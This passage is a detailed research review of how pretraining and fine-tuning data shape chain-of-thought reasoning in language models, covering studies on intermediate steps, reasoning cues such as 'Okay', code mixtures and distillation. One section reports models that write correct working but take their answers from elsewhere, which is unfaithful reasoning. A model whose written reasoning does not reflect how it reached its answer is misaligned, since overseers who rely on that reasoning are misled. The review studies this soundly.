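Many questions require facts that no single document combines. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France seldom mentions the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then describe the climate of Paris, using a kind of sentence that is common in its training data.

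In general, suppose that A influences C only through B. Then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Let each variable be 0 or 1, let B match A 90% of the time, and let C match B 90% of the time. When A is 1, the true probability that C is 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Suppose that the training text shows A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. If the model is asked to estimate C directly from A, it answers 0.5 because it has never seen the two together. Its estimates for the pairs it has seen are slightly too close to 0.5, say 0.86 instead of 0.9. If it goes through B, it arrives at 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.76. The correct value is 0.82, so the intermediate step reduces the error from 0.32 to 0.06 without giving the model any new information.

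Prystawski and colleagues prove a general version of this for a chain of variables of any length, when the training data contains only neighbouring pairs. Their loss combines cross-entropy with a term that pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities. For two variables that never occur together, only the second term applies, so the direct prediction is uniform. The prediction through intermediate variables is a mixture of the true probability and the uniform one, so it is always closer to the truth on average. Each step moves the prediction further towards uniform, so the advantage shrinks as the chain gets longer. Real networks tend to predict each value of C according to how common it is overall, instead of giving all values equal probability, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

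To test the idea on real networks, Prystawski and colleagues created ten artificial worlds. Each had 100 variables with values of 0 or 1, linked at random so that each variable depended directly on only a few others. They trained a separate language model with about 33 million parameters on a million samples from each world. Each sample listed variables and their values in random order. In each world, 25 strongly related pairs of variables never appeared in the same sample, and the researchers tested how well the model could estimate one variable in such a pair from the other.

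The samples came in three main forms. Local samples contained small groups of variables that were close to each other in the network of influences. Wrongly local samples took their groups from a different world's network, so the variables in them were often barely related. Full samples contained nearly all the variables.

Models trained on local samples were significantly more accurate when they generated intermediate variables first than when they answered directly. They did about as well when they chose the intermediate variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help, so the improvement did not come from extra text alone. For models trained on full samples, intermediate steps made no substantial difference. Models trained on wrongly local samples had learned few reliable links to chain together, and their estimates stayed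 close to the overall frequencies.

Models trained on local text also needed less data. Using intermediate steps, they reached their best accuracy after about 200 million tokens. A model that answered directly needed about 650 million tokens of full samples to match that accuracy, even though those samples included the tested pairs.

Each chain is a random sample, and one chain can go wrong. Estimates from one or two chains per question were worse than direct answers, and they became better only after the researchers averaged more than three. The models' direct estimates were already nearly perfect for pairs that did occur together in local text.

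The experiment suggests that step-by-step working should help more with some questions than with others because of which facts appear close together in the training text. It does less to explain why a model would start working step by step unprompted, because every training sample was a list of variables with the target named at the top, and writing other variables before the target was part of the format. Explanations written for people often skip steps, and a model trained on them may learn to do the same.

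### Dividing the text between single facts and worked chains

Prystawski and colleagues trained their models on clusters of related facts, without any worked solutions. Developers now add worked solutions to pretraining text, which leaves less room for other text when the number of tokens is fixed. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the text should be worked solutions.

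The basic experiment by Huang and colleagues uses an invented world with 64 entities and 8 relations. Each relation links every entity to another, as "assessor" might link one person to another, so the world contains 512 facts. A reasoning trace starts from one entity, follows several relations in turn and lists every entity along the way. All 512 facts appear individually in training, but the researchers keep a fraction q of them out of the traces. Each test chain requires at least one of these held-out facts. To pass, a model must use a fact in a chain after seeing it only in isolation.

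For a simplified network without the usual nonlinear parts, they derive the best balance. Let β be the weight of single facts in the loss, 1 − β the weight of traces and L the number of steps in a trace. Early in training, the improvement on held-out facts is approximately proportional to

β · (1 − β) · [β + (1 − β) / (L(1 − q))]

The first factor reflects how well the model has learned the held-out facts, which appear only in single-fact examples. The second reflects how much it has trained on traces, which teach it to look up the right relation at each later step. The bracket reflects how well it has learned the facts inside the traces, because it must learn some of those facts before it can learn which relation to look up. Single-fact examples and traces both teach these facts, but a trace divides its weight among L steps. As the chains get longer, traces therefore contribute less to the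 bracket, and the model depends more on single-fact examples to learn these facts.

With z = L(1 − q), the best weight for single facts is

β* = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1))

| Steps in a trace | Best weight, 30% of facts held out | Best weight, 70% held out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 44% |
| 4 | 60% | 52% |
| 8 | 64% | 59% |

The best weight for single facts always lies between one third and two thirds, so the training mix should include both single facts and reasoning traces. Longer traces use up more of a fixed budget, so longer reasoning does not necessarily call for more examples of reasoning. Huang and colleagues describe the effect of length as surprising. Oddly, keeping more facts out of the traces also lowers the best weight for single facts, because the traces then repeat each remaining fact more often and the model learns those facts better.

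The formula depends on strong assumptions, including a squared-error loss, a perfectly balanced set of relations and a short training period, so Huang and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer with cross-entropy. A mixture beat either kind of text alone, and the best share of single facts generally rose with chain length and fell as more facts were held out. The exceptions were chains of three and four steps with 30% of the facts held out, where several mixtures did almost equally well.

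In a second test, a 12-million-parameter model was trained on English sentences about 32 invented people and the relations between them. Mixtures again did best on chains with held-out facts, and the best mixture for four-step chains had more single facts than the best mixtures for two-step or three-step chains.

The third test is closer to ordinary pretraining. Huang and colleagues trained 150-million-parameter versions of Olmo 3 on 10 billion tokens, split between general mathematical web text and worked solutions. They then measured the models' cross-entropy on the solutions to the GSM8K school mathematics problems.

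| Share of worked solutions | Cross-entropy on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 80% | 2.148 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

Including a small share of worked solutions in the training data helped, but a large share hurt. However, the collection of solutions held only 277 million tokens, so training a model on it alone meant repeating it about 36 times. That model's training loss fell to 0.2 while its loss on GSM8K kept rising, which usually indicates memorisation. The best share might be higher with more worked solutions. Mathematical web text also contains far more than single facts, so this test supports mixing in general better than it supports the formula. A lower loss on written solutions may partly reflect a better match in style rather than more problems solved.

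Huang and colleagues also varied when the worked solutions were introduced, while keeping them at 20% of all tokens. The loss was 1.744 when they were included from the start, 1.853 when they were introduced after 6,000 of 10,000 steps, and 2.411 when they were introduced after 8,000. Starting later also meant concentrating the solutions more, and in the last run they made up all of the final 2,000 steps. The results seem to count against mid-training, which deliberately places such text late, but mid-training mixtures usually keep plenty of other text.

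### When a model ignores its own working

A model can write correct steps and still take its answer from somewhere else. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how errors in the training text affect this. Their transformers had three layers and learned from 2 million short calculations such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

All arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. The model reads the question, writes the middle step and then writes the answer.

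Wang and colleagues corrupted some training examples by replacing a number in the question with a random one, and others by replacing the first number of the middle step. They always kept the final answer to the original question. After training, they changed the middle step and checked whether the model's answer changed. In the example, if they replace 18 with 50, a model that relies on that step should answer 31, while a model that relies on the question should still answer 96.

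When the training text contained no errors, the models relied on the middle step. The loss alone doesn't predict this, because the question and the middle step each determine the answer, so a model could reach zero loss using either. Wang and colleagues attribute the preference to simplicity, since the middle step leaves one operation and the question requires two. They tested this with a question that requires three operations and a middle step that still leaves only one. It then took more errors in the middle step before the models stopped relying on it. In another test, the simpler expression came before the longer one, and the models still relied on the simpler one.

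As errors in the middle step became more common, reliance on it stayed high up to a threshold and then dropped sharply. The threshold depended on how reliable the question was. If 1% of questions and 10% of middle steps contain an error, a model that follows the middle step gets about 90% of answers right, and one that follows the question gets about 99%. When the two disagree, the odds are roughly 11 to 1 that the middle step is wrong. Training with cross-entropy therefore favors ignoring the middle step, even though it is usually correct.

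With these error rates, a model first learned the format, then followed the middle step with about 90% accuracy. It then became uncertain whenever the question and the middle step disagreed, and finally followed the question with about 99% accuracy. Wang and colleagues see the uncertain phase as an early form of checking, because the model's predictions depended on whether the two expressions agreed. They warn that long supervised fine-tuning on imperfect solutions might likewise teach larger models to bypass their written steps.

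The data and the loss alone do not determine which strategy a model ends up with. When 10% of the questions and 10% of the middle steps contain errors, the best policy for a disagreement between them is to split the probability about evenly between the two candidate answers. The model instead spread it over nearly all 97 numbers and was still doing so when training ended. Runs on different samples of the same kind of text switched strategy at different times, and some ended with different strategies. A five-layer model switched to following the question much faster than the three-layer one.

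Wang and colleagues also report that their models relied less on the middle step when the question offered a shortcut, such as multiplication by zero. This is partly a result of how they measured reliance. If the last operation multiplies by zero, the answer is zero whatever the middle step contains, so changing that step shouldn't change the answer even in a model that always follows its working.

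In an online account of the study, Zhong suggests that training on worked solutions with few errors may turn a model that matches patterns into one whose steps actually produce its answers, but adds that this is untested outside artificial tasks. The suggestion could be relevant to a finding, reported by Quanta Magazine, that many steps of large reasoning models barely affect their answers. However, those steps may have little effect for other reasons, such as repeating earlier steps or coming after the model can already produce the answer. Errors in solutions written by people and by models are also far less random than randomly chosen numbers, and a network could learn to recognise them.

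### New combinations of familiar steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) draw the most sceptical conclusion from small models. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, they argue that step-by-step reasoning works on problems like those in training and breaks down on others. Their models transform strings of letters with two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

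| Combinations in the test | Whole response correct |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 100% |
| New combination of operations seen in training | 0.01% |
| One familiar and one unseen operation | 0% |
| Only unseen operations | 0% |

Some models had seen every combination except moving the first letter to the end twice. On that combination, they always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong answer. Other models had learned to change the letters first and then move one, and were tested on the reverse order. Their answers were all correct, but their intermediate strings were all wrong. Both orders give the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN), so a model that kept using the order it had learned would reach the right answer through the wrong intermediate string.

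Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters and producing four-letter strings instead. Models trained only on problems with a fixed number of steps failed when the number of steps changed. Stray tokens in the question lowered accuracy, especially when they appeared among the letters or the names of the operations.

Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem that sets an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new problems than on its training problems. The limit grows with the difference between the two sets, which they measure on a scale from 0 to 1. But an upper limit on the error doesn't show that the error will be large. When the test contains only combinations absent from training, the difference is 1 and the limit exceeds the largest possible loss. The limit would be the same for a model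 that had learned both operations perfectly, so the argument depends mainly on the experiments.

The failures on unseen operations are weak evidence about reasoning, because neither a model nor a person could know what an operation does if the training text never shows it. The failure on new combinations of known operations is more informative, though the training text encouraged it. In the first case above, every training example that moved a letter in the first step changed the letters in the second. A model could fit all of these examples by always changing the letters next, and nothing in the loss favoured reading the name of the second operation instead. With only two operations, the text has very few combinations from which a model could learn that any operation may follow any other. Huang and colleagues used eight relations and many more chains, and with the right mixture their small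 models did better at using facts in chains where those facts had never appeared.

In a blog post, Sean Goedecke objects that results from a model with 600,000 parameters may not hold for one with 1 billion or 100 billion, and that calling a model's reasoning a "mirage" requires comparing it with how people reason. Zhao and colleagues partly answer the first objection by showing similar patterns in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters fine-tuned on the letter tasks. But training a large model on one narrow format can teach it to produce that format regardless of the question, so the fine-tuned models may not show how a large model would handle a new problem without such training. The study doesn't address the second objection, because it includes no human participants.

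Zhao and colleagues also found that a model quickly learned to handle the new combination when they fine-tuned it on additional data, only about 0.015% of which showed that combination. They take this as a sign that success depends on having seen similar patterns. The result is equally compatible with the view that the model already had most of what it needed and lacked only evidence that the new combination was allowed. Although the model seems incapable of the combination at first, it is one of the easier things to teach the model, measured by the number of examples needed.

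## Editing the training data of larger models

Researchers can run similar experiments on a model that solves competition mathematics by restarting training from a saved copy and changing only the text used in a later stage. Olmo 3 suits this approach because its data, training recipe and intermediate versions are public.

### An opening that starts the reasoning

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports that opening the response with "Okay" raises Olmo-3-7B's accuracy from 42% to 78% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Half of the model's correct unaided responses begin with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of the incorrect ones. These figures imply that responses with this beginning are correct about 72% of the time and all others about 30%. The next word after this beginning is "Okay" in 95% of cases.

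The model might simply begin this way on easier problems. To find out, the researchers supplied the opening themselves on every problem and let the model write the rest. The probability of a whole response is

p(opening, rest | problem) = p(opening | problem) · p(rest | problem, opening)

and supplying the opening leaves only the second factor to the model. The resulting 78% was slightly higher than the 75% of a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, though this leaves open how much of that training's gain a cue explains on harder problems.

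The opening also affects which reasoning pattern follows. Phrases about checking the work appeared in 97% of the responses that began with "Okay" and in 5% of those that began with "To".

The researchers found this cue without using any correct answers. They listed the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model was most likely to produce, averaged over 100 training problems. For each opening, they sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems and calculated the entropy of the final answers, which is 0 bits if all 16 agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers. They chose the opening with the lowest average entropy, 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 bits without a fixed opening. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, but when the researchers later tested 500 openings against the answer key, the chosen one's accuracy was within 1.1 percentage points of the best.

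For Qwen3-14B, the same search selected "Alright" and a comma, which raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. The researchers found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B. Arbitrary openings didn't work for Olmo, whose accuracy ranged from 27% to 47% with ten random ones. An automatic method that did use correct answers produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which describes the task better than "Okay" but reached only 67%.

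Opening with "Okay" also lengthened Olmo's average response from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but the extra length alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Some other openings led to responses about twice as long as those after "Okay", yet accuracy was lower than with no fixed opening. When the researchers cut off all responses at the same length, those that began with "Okay" were more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards. Without this opening, the model needed a majority vote over nine responses, using 6.7 times as many tokens, to match the accuracy of a single response with it.

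The cue raised accuracy only when it came early. Without the word "Okay", the model reached 38% accuracy in this test. When the researchers inserted it at the start of the first or second paragraph, accuracy was 69–71%. When they inserted it at the start of the third to sixth paragraphs, accuracy was 23–30%.

### Turning "chicken" into a reasoning cue

Olmo 3's mid-training text contains 148,607 synthetic reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by other models, and 83% of them begin with "Okay". To test whether this association gives the word its effect, the researchers repeated mid-training on three versions of a 10-billion-token mixture. Each run started from the same saved copy of the model and used the same document order and random seed. The first version was the original text. The second replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The third kept that change and also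 replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers.

| Supplied opening word | Original text | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Question:" also becomes "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

The figures are accuracy on MATH-500, and are lower than Olmo's usual scores because the released model had ten times as much mid-training. When the researchers applied the "chicken" edit to all 100 billion tokens, accuracy after "Chicken" was 77%, compared with 18% for the unedited model.

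The responses changed in line with the scores. Given an expression to factorise and the opening "Chicken", the model trained on the original text invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the second version solved the given problem and checked the result, and it still used "chicken" for the bird in ordinary sentences. The model trained on the third version wrote a new question instead of solving the problem when given the opening "Okay".

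Removing "okay" from the mid-training data cut the probability that the model would open with the word from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, a factor of about 300,000. But when the researchers supplied the word, the model reasoned as well as before, probably because "Okay" already raised accuracy at the end of pretraining. How often a model starts a reasoning pattern can therefore change separately from how well it continues the pattern.

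The result for "Hmm" supports the same distinction. Only 13 of the traces open with it, yet it worked almost as well as "Okay". The model may have learned from ordinary pretraining text that both words introduce thinking aloud, in which case training on the traces would have improved what follows either word.

The researchers also edited the training data of SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. Renaming the cue in about 1,500 places raised accuracy after "Chicken" from 1% to 12%, while accuracy after "Okay" reached 19%. With many more traces in the mixture and about 27,700 renamed places, accuracy reached 26% after both words. Accuracy also depended on the text before the word. After the edit that tied "Okay" to questions, accuracy was 2% when "Okay" followed a blank line and 25% when it followed the tag that opens the traces in SmolLM3's training data.

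It is unclear why accuracy without a supplied opening rose from 13.8% to 23.3% and then 26.7%, since the edits only renamed words. Models trained on the edited data started full solutions more often, but the researchers do not establish that this caused the rise. They trained only one model on each version of the data, so chance differences between runs may contribute. But the 35-point change after "Chicken" is much larger, and the same pattern appeared with other words and with SmolLM3.

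In a similar edit, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the mid-training text. They then put either "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt and supplied no opening. Accuracy rose from 6% to 17% with the nonsense instruction and from 12% to 15% with the normal one. Since both rose, some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with the phrase. But the nonsense instruction ended up about as useful as the normal one, so part of an instruction's effect can come from the text that accompanied it in training rather than from its meaning.

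All these edits left the reasoning traces in place, so they show that training data determines which words start a reasoning pattern, but they don't show which data taught the model to carry it out. The effect may also be unusually strong in Olmo and SmolLM3, because their traces so often begin the same way.

### Code and mathematics in pretraining

Developers commonly devote 10% to 30% of pretraining text to code, partly because they expect it to improve reasoning in general. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) summarises the usual arguments that code is logically consistent, builds complex structures from simple ones and is less ambiguous than ordinary language. Ruis and colleagues had also found code overrepresented among the documents that most influenced answers about slopes, both positively and negatively.

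In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch on two versions of a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, one with code and one without. They counted only programs without comments or explanations as code, so text that mixes code with explanations, such as a worked problem in numerical computing, stayed in both versions. They kept the total number of training tokens the same by replacing the removed code with more of everything else.

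As expected, the models trained with code were much better at programming, but their mathematics scores were 14% lower on average. Scores were 23% lower on MATH and 47% lower on OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems, but barely changed on the easier GSM8K. These percentages appear to be relative changes, not percentage points. The general pattern also appeared in models with 1 and 5 billion parameters.

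As the researchers stress, the experiment compares code with the text that replaces it. The training budget is fixed, so if code fills 20% of it, removing the code lets every other kind of text, including mathematics, grow by a quarter. A page of code therefore seems to do less for hard mathematics than an average page of the other text, but this does not mean that training on code damages mathematical ability.

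Earlier studies found that code helps reasoning, and one got its best overall results with about 25% code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that those studies counted web pages and mixed text as code, and that the mixed text produced the benefit. This explanation is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues kept the mixed text in both versions, so their comparison doesn't test it.

The researchers tested a related idea by training a simple classifier to tell code from other text, then using it to find mathematical documents with a similarly structured layout. These documents were about five times as long as typical solutions in the MATH collection and contained more steps (4.4 on average, compared with 3.4). The researchers replaced other mathematical text with them, without increasing the total share of mathematics. Average mathematics scores rose by 18%, with gains of 23% on MATH and 48% on OlympiadBench,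 but scores fell by 6% on GSM8K and by about 1% on programming.

The gains fit the view that visible intermediate steps teach a model to solve hard problems. But the selected documents differed in length as well as structure, and perhaps in subject and quality. A comparison with equally long but loosely organised mathematical text would separate the effects of these differences.

Removing mathematics also had mixed effects. Models trained with mathematics scored 37% higher on competitive programming problems from Codeforces than models trained without it, but 17% lower on CruxEval, which asks what a given program does. Labeling both tests "reasoning" hides this difference. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports similarly mixed effects from code in models with 1 billion parameters, whose training text contained 25%, 35% or 45% code. Models trained on more code tended to score lower on two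 tests of everyday physical reasoning (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and somewhat higher on a test of social reasoning (0.51). Zhao and colleagues found small losses from code on the same two physical tests. Both findings of lower physical scores make sense if text about everyday life teaches physical common sense and code displaces that text, but *The Magic Correlations* warns that effects at this scale may not carry over to larger models.

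### Reasoning data early or late

Developers must also decide when to introduce worked solutions. Huang and colleagues' small models did better when the solutions were included from the start than when they were added late. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) studied this question by pretraining models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One model was trained only on general text, which already included mathematics and code. For the others, 20% of the tokens came from collections of questions with worked answers. One collection was large and varied, with 336 billion tokens of uneven quality. The other had 1.2 million carefully chosen examples with long reasoning.

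The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the small, high-quality collection. In a separate run, they doubled the fine-tuning for the model without early reasoning data to see whether it could catch up.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None, then twice the fine-tuning data | 52.7% | 34.0% |
| Small, high-quality collection | 55.0% | 37.3% |
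| Large, varied collection | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| Both collections | 64.1% | 51.0% |

The averages after fine-tuning are lower because they come from harder tests. Doubling the fine-tuning data did not close the gap. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to further train the model that had seen both collections and the one that had seen neither. The model that had seen both finished with an average of 56.7% and scored 45% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 37.9% and 12% for the other.

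Akter and colleagues conclude that later training cannot fully replace reasoning data in pretraining. Their experiment supports this for the amounts they used, but it doesn't isolate timing. Reasoning data made up a fifth of the 1 trillion pretraining tokens, or 200 billion, so the models that got it early were probably trained on far more of it in total, even after the other model's extra fine-tuning. A test of timing alone would train both models on the same examples the same number of times, but in a different order.

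Part of the final gap may also reflect how the models answer. On two broad exam collections, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the model without early reasoning data averaged 47% after pretraining but 39% after all later training. The test procedures differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the model may have seemed to lose knowledge during fine-tuning because it had trouble producing complete answers in the new format.

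The comparison between the two collections has a similar problem. The researchers conclude that variety matters most in pretraining and quality in fine-tuning. But they must have repeated each of the small collection's 1.2 million examples several times to fill 200 billion tokens, so its weak result may come partly from repetition. The evidence about fine-tuning is clearer. Models pretrained with reasoning data averaged 45% after fine-tuning on the high-quality collection and about 32% on the varied one. In a separate run, doubling the varied fine-tuning data lowered mathematics scores by 5 points.

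Adding the high-quality collection to the varied one made no difference right after pretraining but raised scores by 4 points after fine-tuning. The researchers describe this as a latent benefit that fine-tuning brings out. A simpler possibility is that the model had already seen the fine-tuning examples during pretraining and learned them more thoroughly the second time.

### Abstract data before ordinary text

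Worked solutions teach facts, vocabulary and methods together. To separate these, some researchers first train a model on sequences that have structure but no meaning. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used simple programs to generate tasks such as sorting a list, removing duplicates, combining two lists and balancing brackets, and trained models on these tasks before ordinary pretraining.

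With only 2.1 million tokens of abstract data, a model needed 55% as much web text, or 67% as much code, to reach the same loss as without it. With 10.4 million abstract tokens, it needed 86% as much mathematical text. The main tests used small models, one of which had 124 million parameters, and 0.7 to 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The benefit persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on up to 10.5 billion tokens.

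The researchers used tiny two-layer networks to rule out some simple explanations. On a test of recalling one item from a list of 30 pairs, training first on balanced brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. On this and several other tasks, shuffling the tokens in the abstract sequences removed the gain. Shuffling the trained parameters within each layer also removed most of it, so better-sized starting values alone do not explain the benefit.

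For ordinary text, the researchers discarded what the models had learned about individual tokens, because the abstract symbols had no counterparts in the new vocabulary. Any benefit therefore had to come from the rest of the network. When the researchers kept only some of the layers, the layers that pass information between positions helped most with pure code, while the layers that process each position separately helped most with language.

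These are mostly improvements in predicting text, and a lower loss does not necessarily mean better reasoning. The 124-million-parameter model solved a few programming problems within 80 attempts, while the same model trained without abstract data solved none. This is evidence of a real gain in ability, though the model's ability remained very low.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used richer abstract data and a much larger amount of ordinary text. They generated formal derivations, in which each line follows from earlier ones, from 247 rules of logic. For example, a derivation can conclude "Q or P" from "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F". They first trained a model with 254 million parameters to predict the next line of a derivation, using about 2.5 billion tokens, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

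| Initial training | Average on 17 tasks | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 11.18 |
| Lists: sorting, combining, removing duplicates | 76.8% | 11.09 |
| Balanced brackets | 80.3% | 11.07 |
| Formal derivations | 87.4% | 11.07 |

The model trained on derivations reached an average score of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model without initial training. Their perplexities differ by only about 1%. The model trained on brackets had the same perplexity as the one trained on derivations but scored 7 points lower on the tasks. Models with the same average loss can therefore differ considerably in what they do well.

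The 17 tasks cover string operations, word forms, reading comprehension and combinations of simple skills, so they test language more than mathematical or logical reasoning. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model reached 80%. This excludes tasks that no model could learn and may favour the strongest model.

List tasks brought no gain here, although they had helped in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The amount of data may explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues used about 2.5 billion tokens of list tasks, over a thousand times the 2.1 million that had been enough before, and Jiang and colleagues had found that more was not always better. Another possible explanation is that the early advantage fades as ordinary training continues. Testing several amounts of each kind of abstract data before the same 100 billion tokens would help decide between these explanations.

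### Training on wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Shape of Thought* that model-written solutions with wrong final answers, which developers usually discard, can be better fine-tuning data than correct solutions written by people. They had Gemma-2-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, write many solutions to each training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. They then fine-tuned smaller models on one type of solution at a time.

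On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B reached 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after training on model solutions with right answers and 40% after training on ones with wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B reached 39%, 58% and 59%. The solutions with wrong answers may have led to slightly higher scores than those with right answers because they covered different problems. The larger model that wrote the solutions apparently produced a wrong answer to only 594 of the problems, probably harder ones than average, while the set with right answers was a random sample.

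The human solutions were also a weak baseline. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH-500 after training on them, no better than it did before that training with four worked examples in its prompt. Training on incorrect model-written solutions instead gave a score of only 19%, or about ten more problems solved.

The researchers propose that model solutions are easier to learn from because they resemble text that the smaller model would itself produce. The loss at the start of fine-tuning supports this, since it was 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.58 on model solutions, correct or incorrect. To test the idea more directly, they had the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and the 9-billion-parameter version's from 30% to 37%. Perplexity fell only slightly, from 4.00 to 3.87, so the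 paraphrases may also have helped in a way that perplexity doesn't measure, such as by making the steps easier to follow.

The other explanation is that "wrong" solutions contain mostly valid steps. A solution can set up a problem correctly and fail in the last calculation. The researchers read ten solutions of each type from the larger model. Six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor errors, while four of the ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One of these flawed solutions double-counted some of the ways to choose four courses but still arrived at the correct total of 9.

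To test how much a solution's steps matter, the researchers had the larger model write solutions full of invented formulas and false claims, and mixed these with its solutions that reached the right answer.

| Fine-tuning data for Gemma-2-2B | MATH-500 | Loss at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Model solutions, right answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Model solutions, wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
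| Right answers, with 25% fully flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| Right answers, with 50% fully flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| Only fully flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

Judging by the starting loss, fully flawed solutions were as familiar to the model as correct ones, yet after training on them, it scored below the 12% it had scored without any examples before fine-tuning. A familiar form is therefore not enough for training to help. The validity of the steps mattered more than the form in this test, because replacing valid solutions with fully flawed ones lowered the score by 15 points, while paraphrasing correct human solutions raised it by 3. The paraphrases changed the form only slightly, though, so a larger change might have a larger effect.

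Correctness mattered even more on Countdown, where one wrong operation makes the result wrong. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. Even 16% was an improvement, since the model solved none of the puzzles without examples before this training. The wrong solutions still demonstrated how to use each number once and combine them.

### Style in distilled reasoning

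Training a smaller model on the written reasoning of a stronger one is a form of distillation. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) asked how much of the benefit comes from the style of that reasoning. They analysed about 17,000 successful traces from DeepSeek-R1 and identified four kinds of phrase that mark a change of direction. These phrases signal an error ("Wait"), a check of a result ("Let me check"), an alternative ("What if") or a combination of earlier ideas ("Now I see how"). At least three of the four kinds appeared in 96% of the traces.

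The researchers then instructed GPT-4o, which had no special training for reasoning, to imitate this style. They kept about 18,000 imitations that reached the right answer and took the same number of traces from R1. They also made a version of the imitations that ended in wrong answers and another set with questions and answers but no reasoning.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2, 3B | Ministral, 8B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
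|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Answers without reasoning | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| Imitated style, wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| Imitated style, right answers | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| R1's own traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

The figures are again accuracy on MATH-500. The two smaller models did almost as well when trained on the imitations as on R1's traces, but the gap was wider for the largest. Giving the imitations wrong answers removed over half of their gain in the two smaller models and nearly half in the largest, so the content matters. As in Chandra and colleagues' experiments, the wrong versions contained much valid reasoning. Lippmann and Yang state that their traces were correct up to the answer, and they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning.

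The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style, because all the GPT-4o traces use the imitated style. The gain could come from phrases such as "Wait", from the checking that these phrases introduce, or simply from training on 18,000 valid solutions. It could also come from length, because the fine-tuned models wrote much longer responses. Training the same models on plainly written GPT-4o solutions of similar length would separate these effects.

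But the smaller models can't simply have copied their teacher's ability. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 5 of the 30 problems when it used the imitated style. Qwen2.5-32B also solved 5 before fine-tuning, but 14 after training on GPT-4o's imitations. Most likely, Qwen already had much of the necessary mathematical ability, and the traces taught it to keep working, check its results and try again. The word "Okay" had a similar effect on Olmo without any further training.

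## Changing the prediction objective while keeping the data

The experiments on edited training text kept next-token prediction as the objective. Other researchers keep the text and change what the model must predict from it. If the model then learns a reasoning pattern it had missed, the text already held enough information, and the objective was at least part of the obstacle. Reinforcement learning also changes the objective, but it replaces the text with the model's own responses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

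### One token that needs a plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the star-graph task in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* as a minimal problem that requires looking ahead. Each graph has several arms, which are chains of numbered nodes leading out from one start node. The prompt lists every connection in random order, then gives the start node and the end node of one arm. The model must write the path from the start node to that end node.

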